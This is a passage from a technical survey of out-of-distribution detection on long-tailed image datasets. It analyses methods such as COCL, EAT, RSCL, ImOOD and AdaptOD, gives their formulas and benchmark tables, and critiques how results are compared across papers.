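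#### Calibrated logits

At test time, COCL subtracts $\log \pi_y$ from the logit of each known class and leaves the outlier logit alone. The odds of "outlier" become

$$\frac{P_{\text{cal}}(\text{out}\mid x)}{P_{\text{cal}}(\text{in}\mid x)} = \frac{e^{f_{K+1}(x)}}{\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}/\pi_y} = \frac{1}{K\,r(x)}\cdot\frac{P(\text{out}\mid x)}{P(\text{in}\mid x)}$$

This is the equal-class correction derived earlier, apart from the constant $K$. On CIFAR10-LT, it raises the truck logit by 5.5 and the airplane logit by 0.9.

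Miao and colleagues assign outliers a prior of one, the sum of all the class shares, because they consider detecting outliers as important as classifying known inputs. This prior leaves the outlier logit unchanged. Any other constant would multiply every input's odds of being an outlier by the same factor, so the choice can't affect AUROC or FPR95, but it does affect which inputs get "outlier" as their most probable label. A threshold set before the correction is wrong after it.

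The table shows what each part adds, averaged over the six outlier sets. All figures are in percent.

| Added to the outlier class | AUROC, CIFAR10-LT | Tail accuracy, CIFAR10-LT | AUROC, CIFAR100-LT | Tail accuracy, CIFAR100-LT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 89.91 | 56.52 | 73.56 | 12.06 |
| tail loss | 91.23 | 57.10 | 75.14 | 13.53 |
| head loss | 91.08 | 56.92 | 74.70 | 13.33 |
| calibrated logits | 92.06 | 76.57 | 75.51 | 28.44 |
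| tail and head losses | 91.74 | 57.30 | 76.09 | 13.89 |
| all three | 93.28 | 77.90 | 78.25 | 29.44 |

Calibrating the logits requires no training, yet it gives the largest gain of any single part of the method and nearly all of the improvement in tail accuracy. This correction is a good first step for anyone who already has a model with an outlier class.

#### Results for head and tail classes

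Miao and colleagues also tested detection on head and tail classes separately, which few studies of long-tailed data do. In the table, missed outliers are the percentage of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the images in the group.

| In-distribution images | AUROC, OE | AUROC, outlier class | AUROC, COCL | Missed outliers, OE | Missed outliers, outlier class | Missed outliers, COCL |
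|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT, head | 95.97 | 95.79 | 96.34 | 20.57 | 22.67 | 19.59 |
| CIFAR10-LT, tail | 82.60 | 84.84 | 91.91 | 72.10 | 52.73 | 34.30 |
| CIFAR100-LT, head | 84.42 | 83.85 | 87.73 | 70.17 | 67.94 | 66.01 |
| CIFAR100-LT, tail | 64.08 | 66.11 | 74.85 | 92.48 | 82.53 | 77.01 |

On CIFAR10-LT, COCL narrows the gap in AUROC between head and tail classes from 13 points to 4. Head classes also improve slightly, whereas the class-prior correction of Jiang and colleagues improved tail classes partly at the expense of head classes. This is good evidence that COCL especially helps with rare classes. But each group has its own threshold, so the table doesn't show what share of tail images a detector with one common threshold would reject. On CIFAR100-LT, accepting 95% of tail images still means missing 77% of outliers.

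### EAT: several outlier classes

A single outlier class has to cover everything from buses to beaches. Wei, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *EAT*, argue that such a varied collection is hard to fit into one class, and the mathematics of the final layer gives their argument some support. With one outlier class, the log-odds of "outlier" are

$$f_{K+1}(x) - \log\sum_{y=1}^{K} e^{f_y(x)}$$

The logits are linear functions of the features, and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, so the difference is concave. The rejected region of feature space is therefore convex for any threshold: if the detector rejects two points, it also rejects every point on the straight line between them.

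Suppose there is only one feature, with a known class near 0 and outliers near −3 and 3. A detector with one outlier class can't reject both groups of outliers without also rejecting the known class. A detector with two outlier classes can use one for each group.

The network can overcome this limit by learning features that place different kinds of outliers in the same region. COCL's head loss encourages this. With more outlier classes, the network doesn't need to group outliers this way, but the detector isn't necessarily better.

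#### Virtual labels

EAT adds $k$ outlier classes, three for CIFAR10-LT and 30 for CIFAR100-LT and ImageNet-LT. Auxiliary outliers have no labels to distribute among these classes, so at each training step the network's own prediction supplies a virtual label:

$$\tilde y = \arg\max_{c\in\{K+1,\dots,K+k\}} f_c(x'), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(x') = -\log p_{\tilde y}(x')$$

If the three outlier logits for a beach image are 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5, the image gets the first label and the training step strengthens that choice. The label can change as training continues. This loss also has a weight of 0.05. The detection score is the total probability of the $k$ outlier classes, since the individual classes have no meaning of their own.

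This loss doesn't require the network to use all the outlier classes. If the network assigns more outliers to one class early in training, it could end up assigning nearly all of them to that class, and the method would then behave like a model with a single outlier class.

Wei and colleagues attribute the benefit to the gradient that outliers add to the classification loss. They argue that virtual labels make this gradient vary in direction, which helps training escape poor solutions, while outlier exposure adds a constant gradient. But the outlier exposure gradient also depends on the image and the current weights, so it isn't constant. Their proposition gives both gradients correctly but doesn't show that either improves detection.

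#### Pasting tail objects onto other backgrounds

EAT also creates new training images for tail classes. It cuts a patch from a tail image $x_f$ and pastes it onto a background image $x_b$ from a head class or the auxiliary outliers:

$$x_{\text{new}} = M\odot x_b + (1-M)\odot x_f$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the background remains and 0 where the patch goes. The new image keeps the tail image's label, so a truck pasted onto a beach is labelled a truck. The network then has to recognise the truck itself, because the background no longer distinguishes it from an outlier.

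If a patch misses the truck, the network trains on an image of a beach with some road in it, labeled as a truck. Wei and colleagues reduce the effect of such errors by giving the new images a weight of 0.05. The method adds new backgrounds but no new views of the truck.

EAT also has three final classifiers that share one set of features, and its detection score is the average of their outlier probabilities. After the main training, a short fine-tuning stage uses only in-distribution images and a logit-adjusted loss.

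#### What the parts contribute

The table shows results, in percent, with house numbers as the outliers. False alarms are counted at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers.

| Version | AUROC, CIFAR10-LT | False alarms, CIFAR10-LT | AUROC, CIFAR100-LT | False alarms, CIFAR100-LT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full EAT | 97.92 | 9.87 | 83.11 | 47.78 |
| one final classifier | 97.08 | 13.86 | 80.70 | 52.86 |
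| no pasted images | 96.62 | 14.92 | 79.52 | 55.89 |
| no fine-tuning | 96.10 | 16.87 | 81.77 | 54.53 |
| no virtual labels | 84.91 | 47.46 | 74.04 | 63.58 |

Virtual labels appear to matter most by far, but the last row is a weak baseline. Plain outlier exposure has an AUROC of 95.1% on the same outliers with CIFAR10-LT and 77.6% with CIFAR100-LT. The full EAT method improves on these results by about three and six points, respectively.

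The ablation also doesn't compare several outlier classes with one. In a separate test on CIFAR10-LT, Wei and colleagues found that the number of outlier classes made little difference within the range they tried. A later comparison in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* is slight evidence against their argument. On CIFAR100-LT, a model with a single outlier class and no other additions had an AUROC of 73.9%, against 73.0% for EAT without its fine-tuning stage. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, too, NTOM with one outlier class did better on long-tailed data than SOFL with several. These results give little reason to expect a large benefit from adding more outlier classes, although one may be too few in principle.

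EAT also improved out-of-distribution detection when added to two existing long-tailed classifiers. AUROC rose from 66.2% to 72.4% for RIDE and from 65.0% to 73.1% for GLMC, while accuracy fell by 0.6 and 2.2 points, respectively. Wei and colleagues take the low starting AUROCs as evidence that a good classifier is not necessarily a good detector. The gains may not come from virtual labels alone, because EAT also added auxiliary outliers, which the two classifiers don't normally use.

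### RSCL: class temperatures and selected outliers

RSCL (refined separate class learning) combines a single outlier class with two contrastive losses, and changes how strongly those losses act on each class. The tail loss resembles PASCL's, with tail-class prototypes added as in COCL. For a tail image $x$ of class $c$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tail}}(x) = -\frac{1}{|P(x)|}\sum_{p\in P(x)}\log\frac{e^{z(x)^\top z(p)/\tau_c}}{\sum_{a\in T} e^{z(x)^\top z(a)/\tau_c}+\sum_{x'\in O}e^{z(x)^\top z(x')/\tau}}$$

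where $P(x)$ holds the examples of the same class, $T$ the other tail examples and $O$ the auxiliary outliers. The head loss pulls each outlier towards an outlier prototype $w$ and pushes it away from the head images $H$ in the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{head}}(x') = -\log\frac{e^{z(x')^\top w/\tau}}{e^{z(x')^\top w/\tau}+\sum_{h\in H} e^{z(x')^\top z(h)/\tau_{c(h)}}}$$

The full loss adds these to $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OCL}}$ with weights of 0.05 and 0.1.

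#### A temperature for each class

PASCL uses the same temperature, 0.1, for every class throughout training. In RSCL, the temperature falls over the $E$ training epochs, and falls further for larger classes:

$$\tau_c = \tau\left[1-\sqrt{\frac{e}{E}}\,\sqrt{\hat n_c}\,\right], \qquad \hat n_c = \frac{n_c}{\sqrt{\sum_j n_j^2}}$$

Here $e$ is the current epoch. In CIFAR10-LT, the temperature ends at 0.011 for airplanes, 0.068 for deer and 0.091 for trucks. The rarest class therefore gets almost the same treatment as in PASCL, and the change mostly affects head classes.

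With that change, the airplane's term in the head loss for an outlier with a similarity of 0.5 to an airplane grows from $e^5\approx 148$ at the start of training to about $4\times 10^{20}$ at the end. By then, even a moderate resemblance to an airplane dominates the outlier's loss, so training pushes hard to remove that resemblance.

#### Which outliers to train on

RSCL also sorts auxiliary outliers by the classes they resemble. For every batch of $B$ in-distribution images, it draws $3B$ auxiliary outliers at random and computes how much of each prediction goes to tail classes:

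$$S(x') = 1-\sum_{c\in\text{head}} p_c(x')$$

These probabilities come from the known classes only and sum to one. The top third of the ranking counts as tail-like, the middle third as neutral and the bottom third as head-like. The network receives equal numbers of outliers from each group for the first three quarters of training, and only neutral outliers for the last quarter.

Drawing equally from three equal groups gives, on average, the same mix as drawing at random from the whole set. For most of training, the selection therefore only makes batches more uniform, and any larger effect has to come from the final quarter. The "neutral" outliers are also neutral only relative to the others in the draw, so if the network assigns most outliers to head classes, the middle third will still lean towards head classes.

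In the ablation on CIFAR100-LT, the contrastive losses added little without class temperatures or outlier selection. The outlier class alone had an AUROC of 73.9%, and adding both contrastive losses with a fixed temperature and random outliers raised it to 74.2%. With outlier selection it reached 75.3%, with class temperatures 75.2%, and with both 76.1%. The false-alarm rate with 95% of outliers caught fell from 64.9% with the outlier class alone to 62.9% with all the components.

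### The ImOOD loss

Liu, Fu and colleagues derive a training loss from their ImOOD theorem, discussed earlier. The network has the usual class logits and one more output, $g(x)$, which the sigmoid function $\sigma(g)=1/(1+e^{-g})$ turns into a probability that the input is in-distribution. The loss is meant to make $\sigma(g)$ the probability that would be correct if all classes were the same size.

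1. Compute the correction factor $\beta(x)=\sum_y \gamma_y(x)\,p_y(x)/\pi_y$, where a small extra layer supplies the values $\gamma_y(x)$.
2. Divide $\sigma(g)$ by $\beta$ to get the probability that applies to the imbalanced training data. On the logit scale, the division becomes a subtraction:

$$\frac{\sigma(g)}{\beta}=\sigma(g-\Delta), \qquad \Delta=\log\big[(\beta-1)e^{g}+\beta\big]$$

3. Apply the ordinary binary loss to the corrected logit, with $t=1$ for in-distribution images and $t=0$ for auxiliary outliers:

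$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}} = -t\log\sigma(g-\Delta)-(1-t)\log\big[1-\sigma(g-\Delta)\big]$$

4. Replace $\Delta$ by zero if it is negative for an in-distribution image or positive for an outlier.
5. Add the penalty $\max(0,\beta\,\sigma(g)-1)$, which trains only the layer that supplies $\gamma$.

After training, the detector uses $\sigma(g)$ directly and no longer needs $\beta$, $\gamma$ or $\Delta$.

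#### The sign of the correction

The correction $\Delta$ is positive for a tail-class image ($\beta > 1$) and negative for an outlier with a head-class label ($\beta < 1$). The network is undecided about both inputs below, with $g=0$ and $\sigma(g)=0.5$. The last three rows give the size of the gradient with respect to $g$.

| | Tail-class image, $\beta=2$ | Outlier labelled as head class, $\beta=0.8$ |
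|---|---|---|
| $\Delta$ | 1.10 | −0.51 |
| Corrected logit, $g-\Delta$ | −1.10 | 0.51 |
| Loss without correction | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Loss with correction | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Desired change in $g$ | up | down |
| Gradient without correction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gradient with $\Delta$ held fixed | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Gradient that includes the effect of $g$ on $\Delta$ | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Both losses rise, so the network should learn to more firmly accept the tail image and reject the outlier. Step 4 removes the correction where it would weaken either effect. In particular, an outlier that looks like a truck gets the ordinary loss, which makes the detector less likely to start accepting everything that looks like a truck.

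The last two rows matter to anyone who implements the method. For an in-distribution image, the corrected loss equals $-\log\sigma(g)+\log\beta$. The second term does not depend on $g$, so differentiating the whole loss, including $\Delta$, gives the same gradient as no correction. The gradient for the tail image is larger only if the code treats $\Delta$ as a fixed number. Liu, Fu and colleagues do not specify which they did.

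The formula for $\Delta$ also fails when $\beta$ is smaller than $\sigma(g)$. With $g=0$ and $\beta=0.4$, it requires the logarithm of −0.2. The penalty in step 5 limits the product of $\beta$ and $\sigma(g)$, but this doesn't prevent the failure, so an implementation needs a separate safeguard.

#### Ablations and use after training

In the CIFAR10-LT ablation described earlier, training with a constant $\gamma$ slightly lowered AUROC, while a $\gamma$ learned for each class and input raised it by about two points. Both versions improved FPR95, which is probably the false-alarm rate when 95% of outliers are caught. It fell from 33.4% to 32.7% with the constant $\gamma$ and to 30.0% with the learned one.

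Liu, Fu and colleagues also applied the loss to three other detection scores on CIFAR10-LT, passing each score through a trainable scale and offset to obtain $g$. AUROC rose from 89.9% to 91.5% for MSP after outlier exposure, from 90.3% to 91.4% for energy, and from 88.3% to 89.3% for the Mahalanobis distance.

Applying the correction after training raised AUROC by less than a point. In the better of the two versions, Liu, Fu and colleagues trained a second model with ImOOD, fitted a quadratic curve to its values of $\gamma$ across the classes, and used the curve to correct the original detector. This lowered FPR95 to 30.8%, most of the reduction achieved by the model trained with ImOOD, which reached 30.0%. But someone who can train the second model could use it directly, so this correction is mainly of interest if the curve transfers to other datasets.

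### Balanced Energy and Open-Sampling

#### Imbalance among the auxiliary outliers

Auxiliary outliers are imbalanced too, in the sense that a classifier assigns many more of them to some known classes than to others. Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023) address this in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*. EnergyOE penalises every auxiliary outlier whose energy falls below a margin in the same way. Balanced Energy makes the penalty larger for outliers that resemble the classes to which most other outliers go. In its simplest form, the weight is

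$$Z(x') = \sum_y P(y\mid x')\,P(y\mid\text{out})$$

where $P(y\mid x')$ is the classifier's prediction for the outlier and $P(y\mid\text{out})$ is the share of all auxiliary outliers that the classifier assigns to class $y$. If 40% of outliers go to the airplane class and 1% to the truck class, an outlier that clearly resembles an airplane has 40 times the weight of one that clearly resembles a truck.

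Ordinary re-weighting would instead give more weight to the smaller group. The choice makes sense because most missed outliers have head-class labels, so the heavier penalty applies where detectors fail most often. The lighter penalty on truck-like outliers also makes the detector less likely to reject real trucks. ImOOD's correction for outliers works in the same direction.

The shares come from a classifier that favours head classes, so they do not measure what the auxiliary images contain. The airplane share may be high because many images show aircraft or because the classifier labels ambiguous images as airplanes. The method treats both cases the same way, which is reasonable if the goal is to correct the classifier's mistakes.

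In the comparison by Miao and colleagues, Balanced Energy's AUROC was 0.6 points higher than EnergyOE's on CIFAR10-LT, 1.4 points higher on CIFAR100-LT and 1.7 points higher on ImageNet-LT.

#### Random labels that favour rare classes

Wei, Tao and colleagues (2022) designed Open-Sampling mainly to improve classification on long-tailed data, using outliers to rebalance the training set. Their paper, *Open-Sampling*, proposes giving each auxiliary outlier a random label from one of the known classes. Rare classes are the most likely to be drawn. The probability of drawing class $y$ is

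$$\Gamma_y=\frac{a-\pi_y}{Ka-1}$$

where $a$ is a constant at least as large as the largest class share. The probabilities add up to one, and the largest class always has the smallest.

Averaged over the random draws, the loss on an outlier is $-\sum_y\Gamma_y\log p_y(x')$. This is outlier exposure with $\Gamma$ as the target instead of the uniform distribution. For CIFAR10-LT, setting $a$ to the sum of the largest and smallest class shares gives a target of 13% for trucks and 0.1% for airplanes, where outlier exposure uses 10% for both. The truck target hardly changes, so the main effect is to train the network to give outliers a much lower airplane probability.

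Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested the opposite, a target equal to the class shares, which would be 40% for airplanes. Miao and colleagues object that such a target can strengthen the bias towards head classes. In their comparison, Open-Sampling had a higher AUROC than plain outlier exposure, with 91.9% against 89.8% on CIFAR10-LT and 74.4% against 73.5% on CIFAR100-LT. These results are consistent with their objection but don't test it directly, because the comparison didn't include a target equal to the class shares.

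### When the auxiliary outliers differ from those in use

The CIFAR experiments with COCL, EAT, RSCL and ImOOD all took auxiliary outliers from the same collection of small web images, so they don't show how much the results would change with a different collection. The most direct test would vary the auxiliary outliers while keeping the test outliers fixed, but most of the available evidence comes from varying the test outliers.

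The table compares results on near outliers (CIFAR-10 images) and far outliers (images of house numbers) for models trained on CIFAR100-LT. All figures are AUROC in percent, and each baseline comes from the same study as the method it is compared with.

| Method | Baseline | Near, baseline | Near, method | Far, baseline | Far, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCL | OE | 62.60 | 62.05 | 81.82 | 89.20 |
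| RSCL | OE | 62.07 | 63.14 | 78.53 | 85.31 |
| ImOOD with PASCL | PASCL | 62.33 | 61.53 | 80.19 | 84.20 |

All three methods help considerably with house numbers but make almost no difference with CIFAR-10. EAT's false alarms similarly fell by 10 points with house numbers and by less than three with CIFAR-10.

CIFAR-10 comes from the same web collection as the auxiliary outliers, so sharing a source with the test outliers is evidently not enough. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the auxiliary images separate from the CIFAR datasets, so the auxiliary set was not supposed to include CIFAR-10's cars and trucks, which are hard to tell from the buses and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100. Auxiliary outliers seem to help most when the test outliers are far from every known class. Someone who expects near outliers should look for auxiliary images that resemble particular known classes.

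Miao and colleagues also tested CIFAR10-LT models on two kinds of artificial image, random noise and blobs, which are shapeless patches with sharp edges. With 95% of in-distribution images accepted, plain outlier exposure missed 84% of the blobs, Open-Sampling 34%, Balanced Energy 22%, a single outlier class 7% and COCL 1%. All the methods detected nearly all of the noise images. Training on hundreds of thousands of varied photographs, as outlier exposure does, therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will reject images that look nothing like photographs. An outlier class apparently generalises better to such images, though few real systems will encounter blobs.

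#### Training without auxiliary images

Liu, Fu and colleagues also trained ImOOD with synthetic outliers instead of auxiliary images. They generated the outliers with VOS (virtual outlier synthesis), which models the features of each class as a Gaussian distribution and samples points from its sparse outer region. On a long-tailed ImageNet subset from Jiang and colleagues, this version averaged 79.5% AUROC over four outlier sets, compared with 76.6% for Jiang and colleagues' class-prior method.

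This shows that the loss can work without real outliers, but the comparison leaves out VOS without the ImOOD loss. The gain could therefore come from the synthetic outliers alone, since the class-prior method uses none. Synthetic outliers may also be less reliable for rare classes. With only a handful of training images, the estimated Gaussian may be too narrow or off-centre, and some synthetic outliers could then fall where new images of the class belong.

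#### AdaptOD: updating the detector on test data

*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation* (Miao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes AdaptOD, a method that mainly addresses the mismatch between auxiliary and real outliers. AdaptOD first uses the auxiliary outliers to estimate how a network's predictions for outliers are distributed over the known classes. During testing, it updates this estimate with inputs it has predicted to be outliers, and uses the result to score inputs. A new energy loss supports this by normalising the energy across classes and across samples, so that head classes do not dominate. Unlike EnergyOE, the loss does not require margins.

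AdaptOD therefore adapts on test data. It uses no test labels, but its score for one image can depend on the images that came before it. COCL, EAT, RSCL and ImOOD score each image independently with a fixed model, so comparing their published results with AdaptOD's reflects differences in test-time adaptation as well as training methods. A fairer comparison would also report AdaptOD with its estimate frozen after training, or let the other methods adapt to the same test images.

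Benchmarks suit this kind of adaptation, as they do the graph-based method, because they contain so many outliers. If outliers are rare in use, most rejected inputs will be false alarms, as in the earlier example with 1% outliers. The detector would then update mostly on false alarms, and a disproportionate share of them would be tail-class images. In the worst case, it could learn to treat resemblance to a rare class as evidence that an input is an outlier. Testing AdaptOD on a stream with realistic shares of outliers and classes before relying on it would show whether false alarms on tail classes increase over time.

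## How the methods compare on shared benchmarks

Most studies of long-tailed outlier detection reuse the datasets, networks and outlier sets that Wang and colleagues used for PASCL. Liu, Fu and colleagues compiled results for many methods on this setup to evaluate ImOOD. They did not run most of the older methods themselves. Many of their figures match earlier papers to the second decimal, so the comparison also reflects differences in how those papers trained and measured their methods.

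One of these differences affects the FPR95 column, which mixes two error rates. The results for Open-Sampling, the class-prior method, Balanced Energy and COCL come from Miao and colleagues, who measure the share of outliers missed when 95% of in-distribution inputs are accepted. They point out that Wang and colleagues instead measure the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged when 95% of outliers are caught. The table below shows results on the two CIFAR datasets, with methods grouped by which error rate FPR95 refers to. All figures are percentages.

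| Method | FPR95 counts | AUROC, CIFAR10-LT | FPR95, CIFAR10-LT | AUROC, CIFAR100-LT | FPR95, CIFAR100-LT | AUROC, ImageNet-LT | FPR95, ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | false alarms | 72.28 | 66.07 | 61.00 | 82.01 | 53.81 | 90.15 |
| OECC | false alarms | 87.28 | 45.24 | 70.38 | 73.15 | 63.07 | 86.90 |
| EnergyOE | false alarms | 89.31 | 40.88 | 71.10 | 71.78 | 64.76 | 87.72 |
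| OE | false alarms | 89.77 | 34.65 | 72.91 | 68.89 | 66.33 | 88.22 |
| PASCL | false alarms | 90.99 | 33.36 | 73.32 | 67.44 | 68.00 | 87.53 |
| PATT | false alarms | 91.62 | 29.89 | 76.25 | 62.94 | 74.13 | 80.57 |
| EAT | false alarms | 92.87 | 28.83 | 75.45 | 64.01 | 69.84 | 87.63 |
| PASCL + ImOOD | false alarms (inferred) | 92.93 | 28.73 | 74.23 | 65.65 | 74.69 | 74.37 |
| Open-Sampling | missed outliers | 91.94 | 36.92 | 74.37 | 78.18 | – | – |
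| Class prior | missed outliers | 92.08 | 34.42 | 76.03 | 76.43 | – | – |
| Balanced Energy | missed outliers | 92.56 | 32.83 | 77.75 | 74.86 | – | – |
| COCL | missed outliers | 93.28 | 30.88 | 78.25 | 74.09 | 73.87 | 76.35 |
| COCL + ImOOD | missed outliers (inferred) | 93.55 | 28.52 | 78.50 | 71.65 | 75.84 | 74.96 |

The added PATT row comes from He and colleagues, who used the same datasets and Wang and colleagues' definition of FPR95. Liu, Fu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 73.10% for Balanced Energy on CIFAR100-LT, but that figure is the AUPR in Miao and colleagues' results. The table uses the correct FPR95, 74.86%.

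The labels for the two ImOOD rows are inferred from AUPR. On CIFAR100-LT, COCL with ImOOD has an AUPR of 79.96%. This is closer to plain COCL's 79.37% when in-distribution inputs count as positive than to its 73.58% when outliers do, so the ImOOD result probably follows Miao and colleagues' conventions. By the same reasoning, PASCL with ImOOD probably follows Wang and colleagues' conventions.

The class-prior method reaches 92% in this table, 20 points above MSP, whereas Jiang and colleagues' post-hoc corrections helped little with near outliers on imbalanced CIFAR-10. Miao and colleagues describe the method as fitting the predictions for outliers to a long-tailed distribution, so they probably trained it with auxiliary outliers. The post-hoc correction alone would probably not reach 92%.

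### When the ranking depends on the metric

On CIFAR100-LT, COCL has a higher AUROC than EAT (78.25% against 75.45%) but seems to have a much worse FPR95 (74.09% against 64.01%). Most or all of the FPR95 gap comes from the two definitions of that metric. Udayangani and colleagues list Balanced Energy with an FPR95 of 61.15%, while Miao and colleagues list it with 74.86%. Both papers give it the same AUROC and AUPR, so the definition probably explains the 14-point difference, which is larger than the gap between COCL and EAT. PASCL's FPR95 is 67.44% in the first paper and 79.38% in the second. If COCL's FPR95 differs by a similar amount between the definitions, it is slightly lower than EAT's when both are measured the same way.

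*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* compares COCL and EAT using the same definition of the false-alarm rate, measured when 95% of outliers are caught. On CIFAR100-LT, their false-alarm rates are nearly equal, at 67.87% for COCL and 67.91% for EAT, and COCL's AUROC is 1.7 points higher. On CIFAR10-LT, the differences are small and the ranking depends on the metric. COCL's AUROC is 0.7 points higher, but its false-alarm rate is also 1.4 points higher.

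That comparison may understate COCL's performance. Its AUROC of 91.66% and accuracy of 74.87% on CIFAR10-LT are below the published 93.28% and 81.56%, but close to the 91.74% and 75.20% that Miao and colleagues got without calibrated logits. The re-run may have left out the calibration.

Udayangani and colleagues' results for a pretrained network they fine-tuned on ImageNet-LT show a larger reversal. MSP had a higher AUROC than the nearest-neighbour distance (72.27% against 70.65%), but its FPR95 was about seven points worse (85.09% against 78.14%). Both scores used the same network, so the difference comes from the scores alone. Someone who has to catch nearly all outliers could reasonably prefer the nearest-neighbour distance despite its lower AUROC.

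On ImageNet-LT, the lowest FPR95 that Liu, Fu and colleagues report is 74.37%, for PASCL with ImOOD. This means that a detector that correctly identifies 95% of either the in-distribution or the OOD samples, depending on the definition of FPR95, misclassifies about three quarters of the other group. The definition also affects how large the improvement appears. ImOOD lowers FPR95 by about 13 points from the 87.53% that Wang and colleagues report for PASCL, but would lower it by only about eight from the 82.28% that Miao and colleagues report for the same method.

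### Baselines that change from paper to paper

Results for the same method vary across studies, even under the shared setup. The table gives the AUROC (%) of EnergyOE and COCL in different studies.

| Dataset | EnergyOE, Wang | EnergyOE, Miao | EnergyOE, RSCL study | COCL, Miao | COCL, RSCL study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | 89.31 | 91.92 | 87.98 | 93.28 | 91.66 |
| CIFAR100-LT | 71.10 | 76.40 | 68.76 | 78.25 | 74.68 |
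| ImageNet-LT | 64.76 | 69.43 | 75.57 | 71.85 | 72.10 |

Reported results for EnergyOE on ImageNet-LT differ by almost 11 points, more than the gap between PASCL and the best method in the main table. Its rank on CIFAR100-LT depends on which result is used. It is below plain outlier exposure with Wang and colleagues' result, but above EAT and PATT with Miao and colleagues' result. Balanced Energy, which modifies EnergyOE, appears to improve on it by 6.7 points in the main table, but the improvement is 1.4 points in Miao and colleagues' own experiments.

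A method's results can differ between papers even when repeated runs within one paper agree closely. On the CIFAR datasets, the RSCL study reports standard deviations below one point of AUROC over six runs, yet its EnergyOE result on CIFAR100-LT is 7.6 points below Miao and colleagues'. A small standard deviation means one group's code gives similar results each time, but training length, the mix of images in a batch and the effort spent tuning a baseline can all differ between groups.

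RSCL is missing from the main table for this reason. It beat COCL by 1.4 points on CIFAR100-LT when both ran in the same study, but its 76.11% is two points below COCL's published result. The study also lists a set of 300,000 auxiliary images for the CIFAR experiments, while the others list the full collection of 80 million. For ImageNet-LT, it lists the same datasets as Wang and colleagues and defines FPR95 the same way. RSCL reached an AUROC of 78.90% and an FPR95 of 73.04% there. Both are better than any result in the main table, but EnergyOE also did unusually well in that study, so part of the lead may come from the training setup.

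#### Why COCL had to run again

A different mix of test images would explain the AUPR mismatch that led Liu, Fu and colleagues to re-run COCL on ImageNet-LT. Wang and colleagues tested on 50,000 in-distribution images and 50,000 outliers, so random guessing gives an AUPR of 50% whichever group counts as positive. In Miao and colleagues' results, MSP barely beats guessing, with an AUROC of 55.78%, but its AUPR is 74.18% with outliers as positives and 35.60% with in-distribution images as positives. A test set with two to three times as many outliers as in-distribution images would give roughly these values. PASCL's results also fit this explanation, because its AUROC is 68.00% in both papers while its AUPR with outliers as positives rises from 70.15% in Wang and colleagues' paper to 82.69% in Miao and colleagues'.

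The re-run raised COCL's AUROC from 71.85% to 73.87%. Udayangani and colleagues list 69.93%, so the four available values for COCL span about four points. PATT's lead of 0.3 points over COCL in the main table is therefore too small to show that PATT is better.

### The 2026 re-test

Peng and colleagues avoided some of these problems by holding the scoring method fixed. For the CIFAR datasets, they used models from seven training methods: PATT, PASCL, DARL, AdaptOD, COCL, EAT and a plain classifier with logit adjustment. They included PATT, AdaptOD, COCL and EAT both with and without auxiliary outliers. They applied the same six post-hoc scores to every model: energy, MSP and four versions of the Mahalanobis distance, including HPM.

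The table shows AUROC, in percent, for three of the scores on CIFAR100-LT. Training time is relative to the plain classifier and is calculated, as before, from Peng and colleagues' efficiency score.

| Training | Energy | MSP | HPM | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without auxiliary outliers** | | | | | |
| Plain classifier | 73.44 | 67.96 | 78.35 | 51.91 | 1 |
| AdaptOD | 70.96 | 65.20 | 72.82 | 35.86 | 1.5 |
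| COCL | 70.04 | 66.22 | 76.86 | 45.99 | 1.8 |
| PASCL | 76.20 | 70.74 | 79.30 | 50.88 | 4.5 |
| DARL | 62.17 | 68.54 | 79.31 | 56.63 | 6.8 |
| PATT | 80.29 | 79.75 | 82.61 | 51.33 | 12 |
| EAT | 63.60 | 61.76 | 70.09 | 41.39 | 16 |
| **With auxiliary outliers** | | | | | |
| AdaptOD | 67.22 | 59.85 | 51.42 | 32.98 | 1.6 |
| COCL | 73.46 | 71.03 | 71.40 | 45.10 | 1.9 |
| PATT | 73.86 | 78.73 | 81.41 | 48.22 | 12 |
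| EAT | 68.04 | 62.97 | 63.39 | 43.70 | 17 |

Among the models without auxiliary outliers, DARL is last with the energy score and second with HPM. PATT is first with all three scores in the table, but it falls to 41.33% with another of the six scores, the Mahalanobis distance on raw features with a pooled covariance. The plain classifier comes first with that score, at 54.81%. A paper can therefore change the ranking considerably by testing a new training method with one score and its rivals with another.

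On the two CIFAR datasets, HPM had a higher AUROC than energy for 12 of the 14 models trained without auxiliary outliers, but for only 3 of the 8 trained with them. This is probably because such training directly shapes the classifier's outputs. Similarly, in Udayangani and colleagues' fine-tuned networks, which also trained on auxiliary outliers, MSP had a higher AUROC than both the Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbour distance on all three datasets, by 1.2 to 6.5 points.

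#### How close the plain classifier came

With HPM, the plain classifier reached an AUROC of 78.35% on CIFAR100-LT, within a percentage point of PASCL and DARL. Peng and colleagues emphasise that this is about 95% of the best AUROC in their comparison, PATT's 82.61%. That ratio overstates how close the two are, because random guessing already gives 50%. The plain classifier achieved 87% of PATT's improvement over guessing. On CIFAR10-LT, its best result was 85.67%, against 90.17% for PATT.

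The gap was much wider on ImageNet-100-LT, where the plain classifier had an AUROC of 63.47% and PASCL 88.26%. PASCL's accuracy was also about 20 points higher (66.30% against 46.40%), although the two had been about equal on CIFAR100-LT. By the same calculation as in the table, PASCL took about 33 times as long to train as the plain classifier on this dataset, up from 4.5 times on CIFAR100-LT. The plain classifier may have had too little training. A comparison with equal training time would show whether the gains come from PASCL's loss.

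#### Reasons for caution

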